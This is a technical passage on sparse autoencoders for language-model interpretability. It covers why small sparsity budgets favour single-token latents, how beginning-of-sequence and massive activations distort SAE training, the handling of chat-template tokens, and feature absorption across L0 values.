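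The same paper reports three other percentages that are easy to confuse with these estimates. In its tests, 76% of latents fired on at least one lone token. The researchers then used the responses to predict which tokens activate each latent. Among the 76%, the prediction matched the top token for 39% of latents and at least one token for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. The 39% falls between 35% and 45%, but it is not a share of all latents.

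The 76% can also include latents for properties that tokens share, since a good "country" latent should fire on "Canada" without any context. Weak activations are another problem because, as Dooms and Wilhelm warn, they often don't correspond to anything in the input. A minority of latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents tended to have more interesting meanings.

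When Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table to the SAE that supplied a vector for each token, fewer than 5% of latents responded to any single token. This is the best evidence that word reconstruction causes the token latents. Because the table already supplied each word's usual contribution, a latent for one word would have reduced the error much less.

Strong token dependence also occurs in models newer than GPT-2 Small. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, an average of 40% to 71% of a latent's activation fell on its top 30 tokens, depending on the Gemma 3 setup. These figures cover only latents selected for their response to reasoning texts.

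### More latents, fewer tokens per latent

Dooms and Wilhelm repeated the lone-token test on SAEs of different sizes, counting only strong activations. A typical latent responded to many tokens in small dictionaries, several in medium-sized ones, and a few specific tokens in large ones. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports a similar trend on GPT-2 Small with its stricter definition. As the dictionary grew eightfold, the share of single-token latents rose by a factor of about 1.85, so their number rose about fifteenfold.

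Bricken and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, but the two findings can be compatible. Their smallest dictionaries had latents that fired on every "P", and their larger ones divided such latents by context. As a dictionary grows, rarer words can get their first latents while the most common words, which already have one, get several more for particular contexts. The lone-token test would detect the first change and mostly miss the second, since a latent for "the" in mathematics would not be expected to fire on "the" by itself.

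### Ranking latents by the error they save

Neither Bloom's SAE nor the comparison of dictionary sizes shows what happens when L0 changes, but a simple calculation suggests why lowering L0 should favour latents for words. Suppose every activation has a squared length of 1 and is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other. In this invented example, token identity accounts for 0.6 of the squared length, the topic of the text for 0.3, and everything else for 0.1. A latent for the word then removes 0.6 of the error on each token where it is active, and a latent for the topic removes 0.3.

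With K = 1, only one latent can be active on each token. If the word has its own latent, that latent scores higher than the topic latent, so the topic latent stays off and does not reduce the reconstruction error. With K = 2, both can be active, and the topic latent reduces the error by 0.3.

A latent's value to the SAE also depends on how often it can help. A latent for a word that makes up 4% of all tokens reduces the error by an average of 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 per token. If K = 2, a latent for a topic that covers 2% of tokens reduces it by 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. The word's latent gives the larger reduction at either value of K, so lowering K doesn't affect the word, but it does affect the topic and the less common words that compete with it for a place in the dictionary.

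Suppose 80% of the topic's tokens are words that already have latents. With K = 1, the topic latent can help only on the other 20%, so its average saving falls to 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0012. The table compares this saving with those of latents for three words.

| Candidate latent | Share of tokens | Average saving, K = 1 | Average saving, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common word | 4% | 0.0240 | 0.0240 |
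| Fairly common word | 0.5% | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Topic | 2% | 0.0012 | 0.0060 |
| Less common word | 0.1% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

If the dictionary has room for two more latents, the best additions are the very common word and the topic when K = 2, but the two more common words when K = 1. The topic is worth as much as a word that makes up 1% of tokens at K = 2, but only as much as one that makes up 0.2% at K = 1. So when K drops from 2 to 1, every word with a frequency between 0.2% and 1% becomes worth more than the topic.

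Real activations have many more than three parts, so the change won't always happen between K = 1 and K = 2. In general, if a property $j$ is present on a share $p_j$ of tokens and has strength $s_j$, the average saving $V_j$ from its latent satisfies

$$V_j \le p_j \, q_j(K) \, s_j^2$$

where $q_j(K)$ is the share of those tokens on which the latent is among the K highest-scoring ones. The formula gives an upper limit because the latent may push a weaker one out of the top K. If word identity is usually the strongest part of an activation, $q_j$ for a word is close to 1 at any K. For a topic that is typically the tenth strongest part, $q_j$ is near zero at K = 5 and near 1 at K = 20. Lowering K therefore reduces the value of weak properties, even common ones, and leaves the value of strong ones unchanged.

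The same reasoning applies to other ways of setting L0. Under BatchTopK, tokens share a pool of slots, but in the example every word latent scores about 0.77 and every topic latent about 0.55. If all the words have latents and the average budget is one per token, the words fill every slot. A penalty $\lambda$ on each active latent has a more gradual effect. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the net saving is 0.4 for a word and 0.1 for a topic, so a topic on 2% of tokens saves as much overall as a word on 0.5% of them. Without the penalty, it would save as much as a word on 1%. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3, the penalty on a topic latent is larger than its saving.

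Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive a similar ranking formally. In their simplest model, where every feature is either on or off and has the same strength, the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features. They note that this agrees with an earlier finding by Templeton and colleagues that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data.

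Michaud and colleagues' model does not limit how many latents can be active. It treats the loss on a token as a sum of separate losses, one for each feature, which is possible only if all of the token's features can have active latents at once. A small K breaks that assumption, which is why the topic in the table loses most of its value. The model also assumes that features are at right angles and that each latent responds to only one feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions, for example through absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one.

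A frequent feature can use more than one latent if it varies in several dimensions, like a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its loss by dividing the circle among more latents, each covering a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature behaved like this. The SAE learned just 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that one feature. This could also explain the hundred or more latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found, if the contexts of "the" vary along a few continuous dimensions. But Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in real SAEs. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the origin, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss.

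### Why K = 1 amounts to clustering

With K = 1, the SAE assigns each activation to a single latent and reconstructs it as a multiple of that latent's decoder direction, plus the bias. This is a form of clustering that, in effect, groups activations by direction. The SAE can scale the direction differently for each activation, whereas k-means, the standard clustering method, replaces every point with the centre of its cluster.

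In the invented example, two occurrences of the same word in texts on different topics have a cosine similarity of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for two different words in texts on the same topic. A method that has to put each activation in one group will therefore group by word first. If it has enough latents, it can then divide a word's group by topic, since occurrences of the same word on the same topic have a similarity of 0.9. It can't represent the topic separately from the words without giving up the larger reduction in error that comes from grouping by word.

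Suppose the text contains 500 words and 20 topics, in every combination. With K = 2, a dictionary of 520 latents can represent all of them with an error of 0.1. With K = 1, the dictionary needs a separate latent for each combination, 10,000 in total, to reach the same error. If a K = 1 dictionary has only 500 latents, the best option is to assign one to each word, which leaves an error of about 0.4.

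*SplInterp* (2025) describes SAEs as an extension of k-means. A TopK SAE divides the space of activations into regions according to which latents are active, with up to one region for each possible choice of K latents. A dictionary of 16,384 latents therefore allows at most 16,384 regions at K = 1, but about 134 million at K = 2. Even a slightly larger K lets an SAE describe many different activations by combining latents, which reduces the need for a latent per word.

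This comparison is exact only at K = 1, and hardly anyone trains SAEs with K that small. At K = 32 or 64, an SAE can represent the word and dozens of other properties. The argument then implies that the SAE will lose weaker properties as K falls, but not that words will take up the whole dictionary.

Gao and colleagues provide some evidence for that prediction. They replaced each latent's activation with the value that a short token pattern predicted for it, decoded the result, and substituted it for the real activation at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. This substitution harmed the model's predictions less when the SAE had more latents in total and a smaller K, so token patterns captured more of what the sparser SAEs represented. This is stronger evidence than a good average fit between patterns and latents, because latents that contribute little to the reconstruction also have little effect on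 this test. The result doesn't distinguish latents for words from latents for short phrases.

### Single-token latents are most common for mid-frequency words

Cho and colleagues ranked tokens by frequency and compared the single-token latents in the first layer of GPT-2 Small with the other latents in that layer. They found that the most common words were not the first to have their own latents, which suggests that frequency isn't the only factor.

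| Frequency rank of the top token | Single-token latents | Other latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Above 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Tokens of medium frequency are 2.5 times as common among single-token latents as among other latents. Cho and colleagues suggest that these tokens are common enough to be worth representing separately, but not so common that the model represents them mainly through context, as it may do with function words like "of".

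The result looks like weaker evidence against the frequency explanation once you account for the number of tokens in each group. The layer has 331 single-token latents, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. There are roughly 19 of these latents for the 1,000 most common tokens, 24 per 1,000 tokens in the middle group, and 2 per 1,000 for the rest. Common and mid-frequency tokens are therefore about equally likely to have a single-token latent, and both are about ten times as likely to have one as rare tokens.

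The frequency ranking still predicts more than 19 latents for the 1,000 most common tokens, since the layer's dictionary has 24,576 latents, easily enough for one each. The gap criterion may explain some of the missing latents, because a frequent word is more likely to produce two nearly equal top activations. Several latents may also represent a common word together, with none representing it alone. Cho and colleagues use this kind of sharing to explain why results for function words vary so much between SAEs.

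They also rejected the hypothesis that the number of single-token latents for a word is proportional to its frequency. This is consistent with the ranking argument, which predicts one latent for every word above some cut-off, and more than one only if the word's activations vary enough to justify it.

These results also don't directly contradict Dooms and Wilhelm's measurements, because the two studies examined different layers. Cho and colleagues found only one single-token latent at layer 8, too few to compare by frequency. A better test would be to count how many latents in the layer 8 SAE have each word as their top token, and plot that count against the word's frequency. If the explanation is right, the count should rise with frequency, and more steeply for SAEs with a smaller K.

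### Similarity to a word is not a measure of importance

An SAE benefits from word latents because an activation resembles the unigram activation of its last token, but the rest of the activation may still matter to the model. Squared error counts every direction equally, while later layers may depend heavily on a direction that contributes little to the activation's total length. For example, the activations for "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" could have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the model would still need the remaining difference to predict which words are likely to come next.

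The same caution applies to Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that the last three tokens are enough to approximate an activation in GPT-2 Small, because they measured the approximation by cosine similarity. Testing whether the model needs the earlier context would require replacing the full activation with the three-token approximation and measuring how much the predictions change.

Gao and colleagues found a clear case in which reconstruction error did not reflect how much activations matter to the model's predictions. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, activations at the first position of a sequence are more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. Their SAEs reconstructed these activations with unusually low relative error, but replacing them with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions.

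## Why the beginning-of-sequence token gets special treatment, and how to handle it

The beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) has no earlier context, so its activation is the same in every sequence. In many models this activation also has a far larger norm than the others. An SAE can easily learn to reconstruct BOS because its activation never changes, and any error in doing so adds a lot to the loss because the activation is so large.

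Massive activations at other positions are nearly constant too. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, replaced the massive values with averages from different text, using one average for the first position and another for later ones. LLaMA-2-7B predicted WikiText articles as well as before, with a perplexity of 5.13 (lower is better). Setting the values to zero instead raised perplexity to about 8,977. The model therefore needs these values to be large, but doesn't need them to vary with the text. Zeroing did much less damage in some other models, such as Gemma-2-9B, where perplexity rose only from 6.38 to 7.09.

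Sun and colleagues trace attention sinks to the same constancy. The model rescales activations to a common length before each attention layer. When a few huge values dominate an activation, rescaling shrinks the other values to almost nothing. The resulting vector is nearly the same every time, so attention heads can learn to pick it out.

### Which models have an oversized first token

Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma models, among others, but none in OLMo-2-7B. The original Gemma and Gemma 2 models had them only when the input included BOS. The Gemma 3 models had them either way, although the activations were smaller without BOS. In two Gemma 3 models and Falcon-7B, some occurred at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold".

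Delisle and Tan measured how much such tokens dominate the data an SAE learns from. The table gives the share of total variance that lies along the direction in which activations vary most. The sequences were up to 128 tokens long.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS in the input | 98.2% | 91.3% |
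| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS in the input | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with BOS, nearly all of the excess comes from the start of the sequence. In Pythia, Qwen, and Llama without BOS, dropping the first position changes little, so later tokens must also have very large activations along the same direction. Keeping BOS in Llama's input and discarding its activation afterwards is therefore better than running Llama without it.

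In Gemma-2-2B, dropping only the first position in the array left the share at 67%, while dropping special tokens as well reduced it to 15%. Padding in front of BOS would explain the difference, because it would move BOS out of the first position. Filtering by token ID rather than by position avoids this problem.

The size of the BOS activation also depends on the layer. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured its length at every layer of six models from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families. It typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. In LLaMA3 8B, removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to BOS prevented this growth. Near the end of the models, the other tokens' activations grew until the BOS activation was less than ten times as long as theirs.

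Delisle and Tan found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B, where the leading direction accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. By contrast, Owen and colleagues found that massive activations kept growing through the layers of Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models. Anyone training an SAE should therefore measure activation lengths at the layer they plan to use.

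### How one token can dominate the loss

A simple calculation shows how much a single long activation can matter. Suppose that a sequence has $T$ tokens, and that BOS is $r$ times as long as each of the others. Its share of the total squared length is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + T - 1}$$

With $r = 100$ and $T = 128$, the share is 10,000 / 10,127, or about 98.7%. If you scale every activation to unit length, it falls to 1/128, or about 0.8%. These numbers are illustrative, but a ratio of 100 is modest for the middle layers of many models.

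Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove more generally that a single direction accounts for at least $(c + \alpha)/(c + 1)$ of the activations' total squared length. Here $c$ is the squared length of the BOS activation divided by the sum of the others' squared lengths, and $\alpha$ measures how closely the others line up with BOS, from 0 to 1. In the example, $c$ is about 78.7, so the bound is 98.7% even if the other activations don't line up with BOS at all.

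Longer sequences weaken the effect. When Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M, the leading direction accounted for 88% of the variance with 128-token sequences, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The formula gives 88%, 64% and 31% for one token whose activation vector is 30 times as long as the others. But a single token can't be the whole explanation, because dropping the first position only reduced the share at 128 tokens from 88% to 80%.

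In the example with $r = 100$, leaving 1% of the squared length of BOS unexplained adds 100 to the loss, while leaving 20% unexplained for every other activation adds only about 25 in total. Early in training, fitting BOS therefore reduces the loss faster than anything else. However, one latent can remove the entire error on a constant vector, so the length of BOS explains why an SAE would learn a latent for it early, but not why it would learn dozens.

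The length of the token's activation vector also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of quality. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only 67% of the variance outside the leading direction.

### Why TopK uses many latents for a constant vector

TopK allows the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token as many active latents as any other token. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were at least partly aligned with the leading direction.

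Several latents can replace one because their errors can cancel. Suppose the SAE has to reconstruct the vector (100, 0). A latent pointing along (1, 0) can do this at a strength of 100. Two latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it, at a strength of about 83 each, because their second components cancel. Both solutions have zero error, and TopK does not favor the first.

An L1 penalty should favour the single latent, because the strengths then add up to 100 instead of 167. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, and the solution became more consistent. Among the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, the share that reappeared with a different random start rose from 6% to 95%. But the penalty did not reduce the solution to one latent, and the number of latents partly aligned with the leading direction rose from 65 to 1,307.

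Initialising one latent along the leading direction came closer to that goal, reducing the median number of partly aligned latents from 65 to one. However, the unexplained variance outside that direction rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

Doubling the dictionary size left the median number of BOS latents at 64, so the number of slots for active latents may determine how many represent BOS. If so, lowering K in a TopK SAE should reduce the number of BOS latents, and BOS would be a poor explanation for token fixation at low L0, at least under TopK. Either way, BOS latents make up only about 1% of the latents that still fire.

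### Competition for slots under BatchTopK

BatchTopK pools the slots of a whole batch, so a BOS activation can use more than K of them. For example, with K = 10, a batch of 4,096 activations from 128-token sequences has 40,960 slots and contains 32 BOS activations. If each of those activated 640 latents, they would use 20,480 slots, half the total. The other 4,064 tokens would average about five latents each instead of ten.

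At K = 80, the same 20,480 slots would be only 6% of the budget, so this mechanism, unlike the TopK one, could make BOS a bigger problem as L0 falls.

The example assumes that the SAE receives raw activations, so a latent's score grows with the activation's length. Suppose ordinary activations have a length of 10 and a latent needs a score of 1 to fire. Ignoring biases, a latent whose encoder direction has unit length then needs a cosine of 0.1 with an ordinary activation. For a BOS activation 100 times as long, a cosine of 0.001 is enough, and nearly half the latents in an untrained dictionary would fire. Training should stop most of them from firing on BOS, because each unneeded latent adds a large error. Groups of latents whose errors cancel could still fire, since the loss doesn't penalize the number of active latents.

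Naihin and Stambler found evidence that in Qwen3-8B, extra latents fire on tokens with long activation vectors. They compared a standard BatchTopK SAE with one whose scores depend mainly on direction, both with K = 80. The standard SAE had 55,789 latents with no counterpart in the other dictionary, and 86% of their firings were on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. On tokens that activated the direction-based SAE's unmatched latents, the standard SAE used 328 latents per token, compared with 122.

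A quarter of all tokens is far more than BOS alone, so this result shows an effect of length in general. It also gives little reason to think the effect is worse at low L0. When Naihin and Stambler tested how well the best single latent detects a known concept, the direction-based SAE was ahead by 8 to 11 percentage points at both K = 10 and K = 160.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found that BOS used fewer latents than other tokens. The SAEs were trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and let the number of active latents vary between tokens. Most tokens clustered around one number of latents, while BOS formed a separate peak at a lower number, about 10. Ayonrinde remarks that an ideal SAE would need only one latent for BOS.

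Those SAEs used one of two selection rules. Mutual Choice keeps the highest scores in the whole batch, as BatchTopK does, while Feature Choice assigns a set number of tokens to each latent. It's unclear from the description of the result which rule produced it. With either rule, Ayonrinde first scaled every activation to unit length, so BOS gained no advantage from the size of its activation.

| Case | Activation lengths | Selection rule | Latents on BOS or similar tokens |
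|---|---|---|---|
| Invented BatchTopK example | Raw, with BOS 100 times as long | Highest scores in the batch | 640, by assumption |
| Delisle and Tan | Centred on the mean, otherwise unchanged | 64 highest scores per token | About 63 |
| Ayonrinde | Scaled to unit length | Highest scores per batch or per latent | About 10 |

Bussmann and colleagues also found that BOS used very few latents under BatchTopK. Both studies that counted latents on BOS under flexible selection rules thus found low usage, and the case in which BOS uses half the budget remains hypothetical. Counting the slots BOS uses in each training batch would show whether it takes up that much of the budget in a particular SAE.

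### Chat-template tokens

Chat models use a template that puts special tokens around each turn. If every dialogue opens with the same markers and system prompt, the activations of these opening tokens are as constant as BOS's, and each token could get its own latent. Later markers come after the user's text, so their activations vary and may contain information about that text.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, studied how the training text affects the reconstruction of these tokens. SAE training pipelines often join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of, for example, 2,048 tokens, so the model can attend from one document to an unrelated one before it. Li and colleagues' method, FAST, runs each dialogue through the model separately, with its chat template. They compared FAST with training on blocks made from the same dialogues and on blocks made from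 general text, using seven Llama and Qwen models.

The squared errors here are base-2 logarithms, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of 2. For a ReLU SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the error on special tokens was 5.20 with blocks of general text, 1.51 with blocks of dialogues, and 0.65 with FAST. Switching from general text to dialogues reduced the error by a factor of about 13, and separating the dialogues, as FAST does, reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. Most of the improvement came from training on text that contains chat markers.

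Separating the dialogues helped more on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With both methods limited to 2,048 tokens, FAST's error was about one-sixth of the error with blocks of dialogues on special tokens, and two-thirds of it across all tokens.

Li and colleagues argue that unrelated context makes the training signal noisier, and they attribute the improvement to its absence. But FAST also gives the SAE more examples of the first position, because every dialogue begins a new sequence. They tested their explanation by putting 512 unrelated tokens in front of each dialogue, which made the gradients noisier early in training. The added tokens also moved the dialogue's opening tokens away from the first position, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

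These results concern reconstruction error, not how many latents the markers use. Li and colleagues also had a language model rate how clear a pattern each latent follows. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21% of latents were rated high with FAST, compared with 10% for blocks of dialogues. The ratings used only each latent's five strongest examples, so a latent that fires on a single chat marker could get the top rating.

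### How to test whether BOS is causing a problem

You can test the effect of BOS on a dictionary by comparing SAEs that treat it differently:

1. Score BOS, other special tokens and ordinary tokens separately. For each group, record the reconstruction error, the average number of active latents, and how many latents fire almost only on that group.
2. Plot the lengths of the activations at the layer where the SAE will be trained, and list the tokens whose activations exceed ten times the median length.
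3. Train a second SAE without the outliers, or with every activation scaled to unit length. Keep BOS in the model's input, and leave everything else as it was for the first SAE.
4. Compare the SAEs on ordinary tokens only. If BOS was using capacity that other tokens needed, the second SAE should have a lower error there, and fewer latents that stand for single words.

The cutoff in the second step needs checking at each layer. Delisle and Tan tried several cutoffs on Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, cutoffs between 5 and 20 times the median removed about 0.8% of the activations, or roughly one per 128-token sequence. This reduced the leading direction's share of the variance from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30, a cutoff of 10 times the median removed the outliers, but a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing.

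Delisle and Tan also ran the comparison, using TopK SAEs with K = 64. One SAE received all activations, and another only those shorter than ten times the median length. A third method, which they call bypass, subtracts each activation's component along the leading direction, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the table, the bypass SAE has 63 latents per token plus the stored component, so its total budget is also 64.

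| Model | Unexplained variance on ordinary tokens: standard | Outliers removed | Bypass | Prediction loss with all activations replaced: standard | Outliers removed | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 4.11 | 5.32 | 4.12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 23.6% | 2.50 | 2.87 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 3.04 | 3.77 | 3.04 |

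The unexplained variance excludes the leading direction. Removing the outliers barely improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens in three models and made it worse in Qwen. So BOS and similar tokens were not taking much capacity away from words and topics in these SAEs, as expected under TopK, where tokens don't compete for slots. Repeating the comparison with BatchTopK at K = 10 would test the slot example much better.

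Bypass helped substantially only in Qwen, the model where one direction dominates most. Delisle and Tan also tested how well the latents detect known properties by training classifiers on 20 latents at a time for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, so removing the outlier direction doesn't seem to give an SAE many better latents for meaning.

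Scaling activations to unit length had little effect on reconstruction in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a related method that also subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates raised the unexplained variance from 32% to 47%, so rescaling is not always safer than excluding outliers. Rescaling also discards each activation's length, which must be stored separately to recover the original vector.

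### What released SAEs and training libraries do

According to Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope all exclude start, end and padding tokens. In most of the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs they tested, the unexplained share of variance was only slightly higher outside the leading direction than overall. In Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, it was typically about twice as high outside that direction as overall. This implies that one direction still held about half of the variance after those tokens were removed. That fits Owen and colleagues' finding that some Gemma 3 models have massive activations at ordinary words, which filtering out special tokens would not remove.

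The creators of Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, instead removed activations of extreme length. Anyone using these SAEs has to apply a similar filter. When Delisle and Tan applied one of the SAEs to every token at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, its squared error outside the leading direction was 178 times the variance there. After they removed the outliers, the SAE left only 25% of that variance unexplained.

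SAELens' *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens library, describes an option for normalising activations. Its example setting, `expected_average_only_in`, uses an average over the data, so BOS activations stay just as large relative to those of other tokens. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a guide to another library, describes a component that can filter out unneeded tokens while generating activations.

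Defaults can change between versions, so it is best to check them in SAELens, dictionary_learning (another open-source library) or whatever other code is used. One way is to take a batch of activations just before it enters the SAE, count how many come from BOS, and compare their lengths with the median length. Adding BOS to the model's input and discarding its activation are separate choices, and this check also shows whether the library does both.

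### What is lost by excluding special tokens

An SAE that was never trained on BOS activations can't reconstruct them. In the comparison above, replacing every activation with its reconstruction gave GPT-2 a prediction loss of 5.32 with the SAE trained without outliers, compared with 4.11 with the standard SAE. The attention heads that use the first token as a sink no longer receive the vector they depend on, which makes the SAE look much worse than it is on ordinary text.

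The BOS activation is the same every time, so you can leave it unchanged when replacing the others. The dictionary will then contain no latents for whatever the model does with BOS, which matters only if you're studying attention sinks or massive activations.

Excluding chat markers is riskier than excluding the beginning-of-sequence token. Li and colleagues selected latents highly active on markers such as the one that opens a turn, and amplified them while the model answered 1,010 instructions. Moderate amplification made the answers more relevant and engaging, but strong amplification made them repetitive. These latents affect the model's output, although the experiment doesn't establish what information they represent. Someone training an SAE for a chat model should therefore keep the markers that come after the user's text and score them separately from ordinary words.

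## How a small budget merges concepts and favours single words

If each latent represents a single feature, ranking latents by how much they reduce error suggests that a dictionary loses its weaker properties, such as topics, as L0 falls. But training can also change what the latents represent. An SAE that may activate only a few latents can lower its loss by combining several features into one direction. This is especially likely for words, since many of a word's features occur together every time the word does.

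### How a latent for "short" takes over "starts with S"

The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" has to activate both on that word. It can get the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent off on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

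"A is for Absorption" takes its main example from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, was trained to detect tokens that start with S. Latent 6510 seemed to detect the same thing, since it fired on most of these tokens. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe still detected the letter there and the model could still spell the word. Latent 1085, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

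The researchers then checked whether latent 1085 carried the information about the letter. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the letter direction. Removing latent 1085 affected the model's answer about the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. When they removed only the part of latent 1085 that excludes the letter direction, there was no significant effect.

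Chanin and colleagues also prove that an L1 penalty rewards absorption. Let $p$ be the direction of the general feature ("starts with S") and $c$ the direction of the specific one ("short"). Both have length one, they are at right angles, and $c$ never occurs without $p$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$e_p = p - \delta c, \qquad e_c = c, \qquad d_p = p, \qquad d_c = c + \delta p$$

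Here $e$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ is its decoder direction. When both features are present with strength 1, the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$, exact for every $\delta$. The strengths add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is smallest at full absorption ($\delta = 1$). The proof lets $d_c$ grow longer as $\delta$ rises. If every decoder direction must have length one, as in many SAEs, the sum falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty.

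TopK has no sparsity penalty, so absorption helps only if the slot it frees can be used to reduce the error. Suppose that "short" appears in a text about films, with strengths of 3 for the word, 2 for the letter and 1 for the topic. With K = 2, separate latents reconstruct the word and the letter but miss the topic, for a squared error of 1. A latent that combines the word and the letter leaves a slot for the topic, which reduces the error to zero. With K = 3, separate latents also reconstruct the activation perfectly. TopK training should therefore favour absorption more strongly as K falls. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs they trained on Llama-3.2-1B.

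Absorption can also be partial, and it does not require a strict hierarchy between features. In one toy experiment, the specific feature occurred with the general feature only 95% of the time. The general latent fired at 1.00 when its feature occurred alone, but at 0.67 when the specific feature was also present.

### Absorption at different values of L0

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which the probe detects the first letter but none of the SAE's main latents for that letter activate. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent pointed partly along the letter direction and had a much larger effect on the model's spelling than any other. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens on which the probe correctly detects the letter. In Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the rate was higher at lower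 L0 and in the larger dictionaries.

At low L0, the latents for letters usually fired on correct words but missed many of them, while at high L0 they detected more but also fired on wrong words. The best balance was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but this varied by letter. SAEs with low L0 also split a letter among several latents more often, such as one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

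The absorption rate probably understates the problem, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the letter direction or the main latent still fires weakly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, use a score that includes both:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

$M$ is the amount of the letter direction that the main latents add to the reconstruction, and $A$ is the amount that other latents add. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others contribute 3, the score is 0.75. The score is zero if the main latents account for all of the letter direction in the activation. The final result averages the score over the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary, so a rare word counts as much as a common one.

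Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 on the same text in the same order. Absorption was lower at higher L0. It rose with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The tests leave out BOS and other special tokens, so those tokens can't explain the trend.

This is the best available evidence that a small L0 increases absorption, but the score may also reflect other problems. With the settings listed in the paper, a latent counts towards $A$ if it adds any positive amount of the letter direction, however small. A latent that contains some of that direction because of feature mixing would therefore also raise the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, doesn't settle this because it left out the absorption metric,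 which it considered a diagnostic for one specific failure rather than a measure of general quality.

Both measurements also depend on using first letters as the general feature. The specific cases of "starts with S" are words, so the latents that absorb it will usually be word latents. In a hierarchy such as "animal", "mammal" and "pig", a latent for mammals could absorb the "animal" direction without depending on any particular word. The results show that letter latents lose coverage to word latents at low L0, but not how often latents for other kinds of features do.

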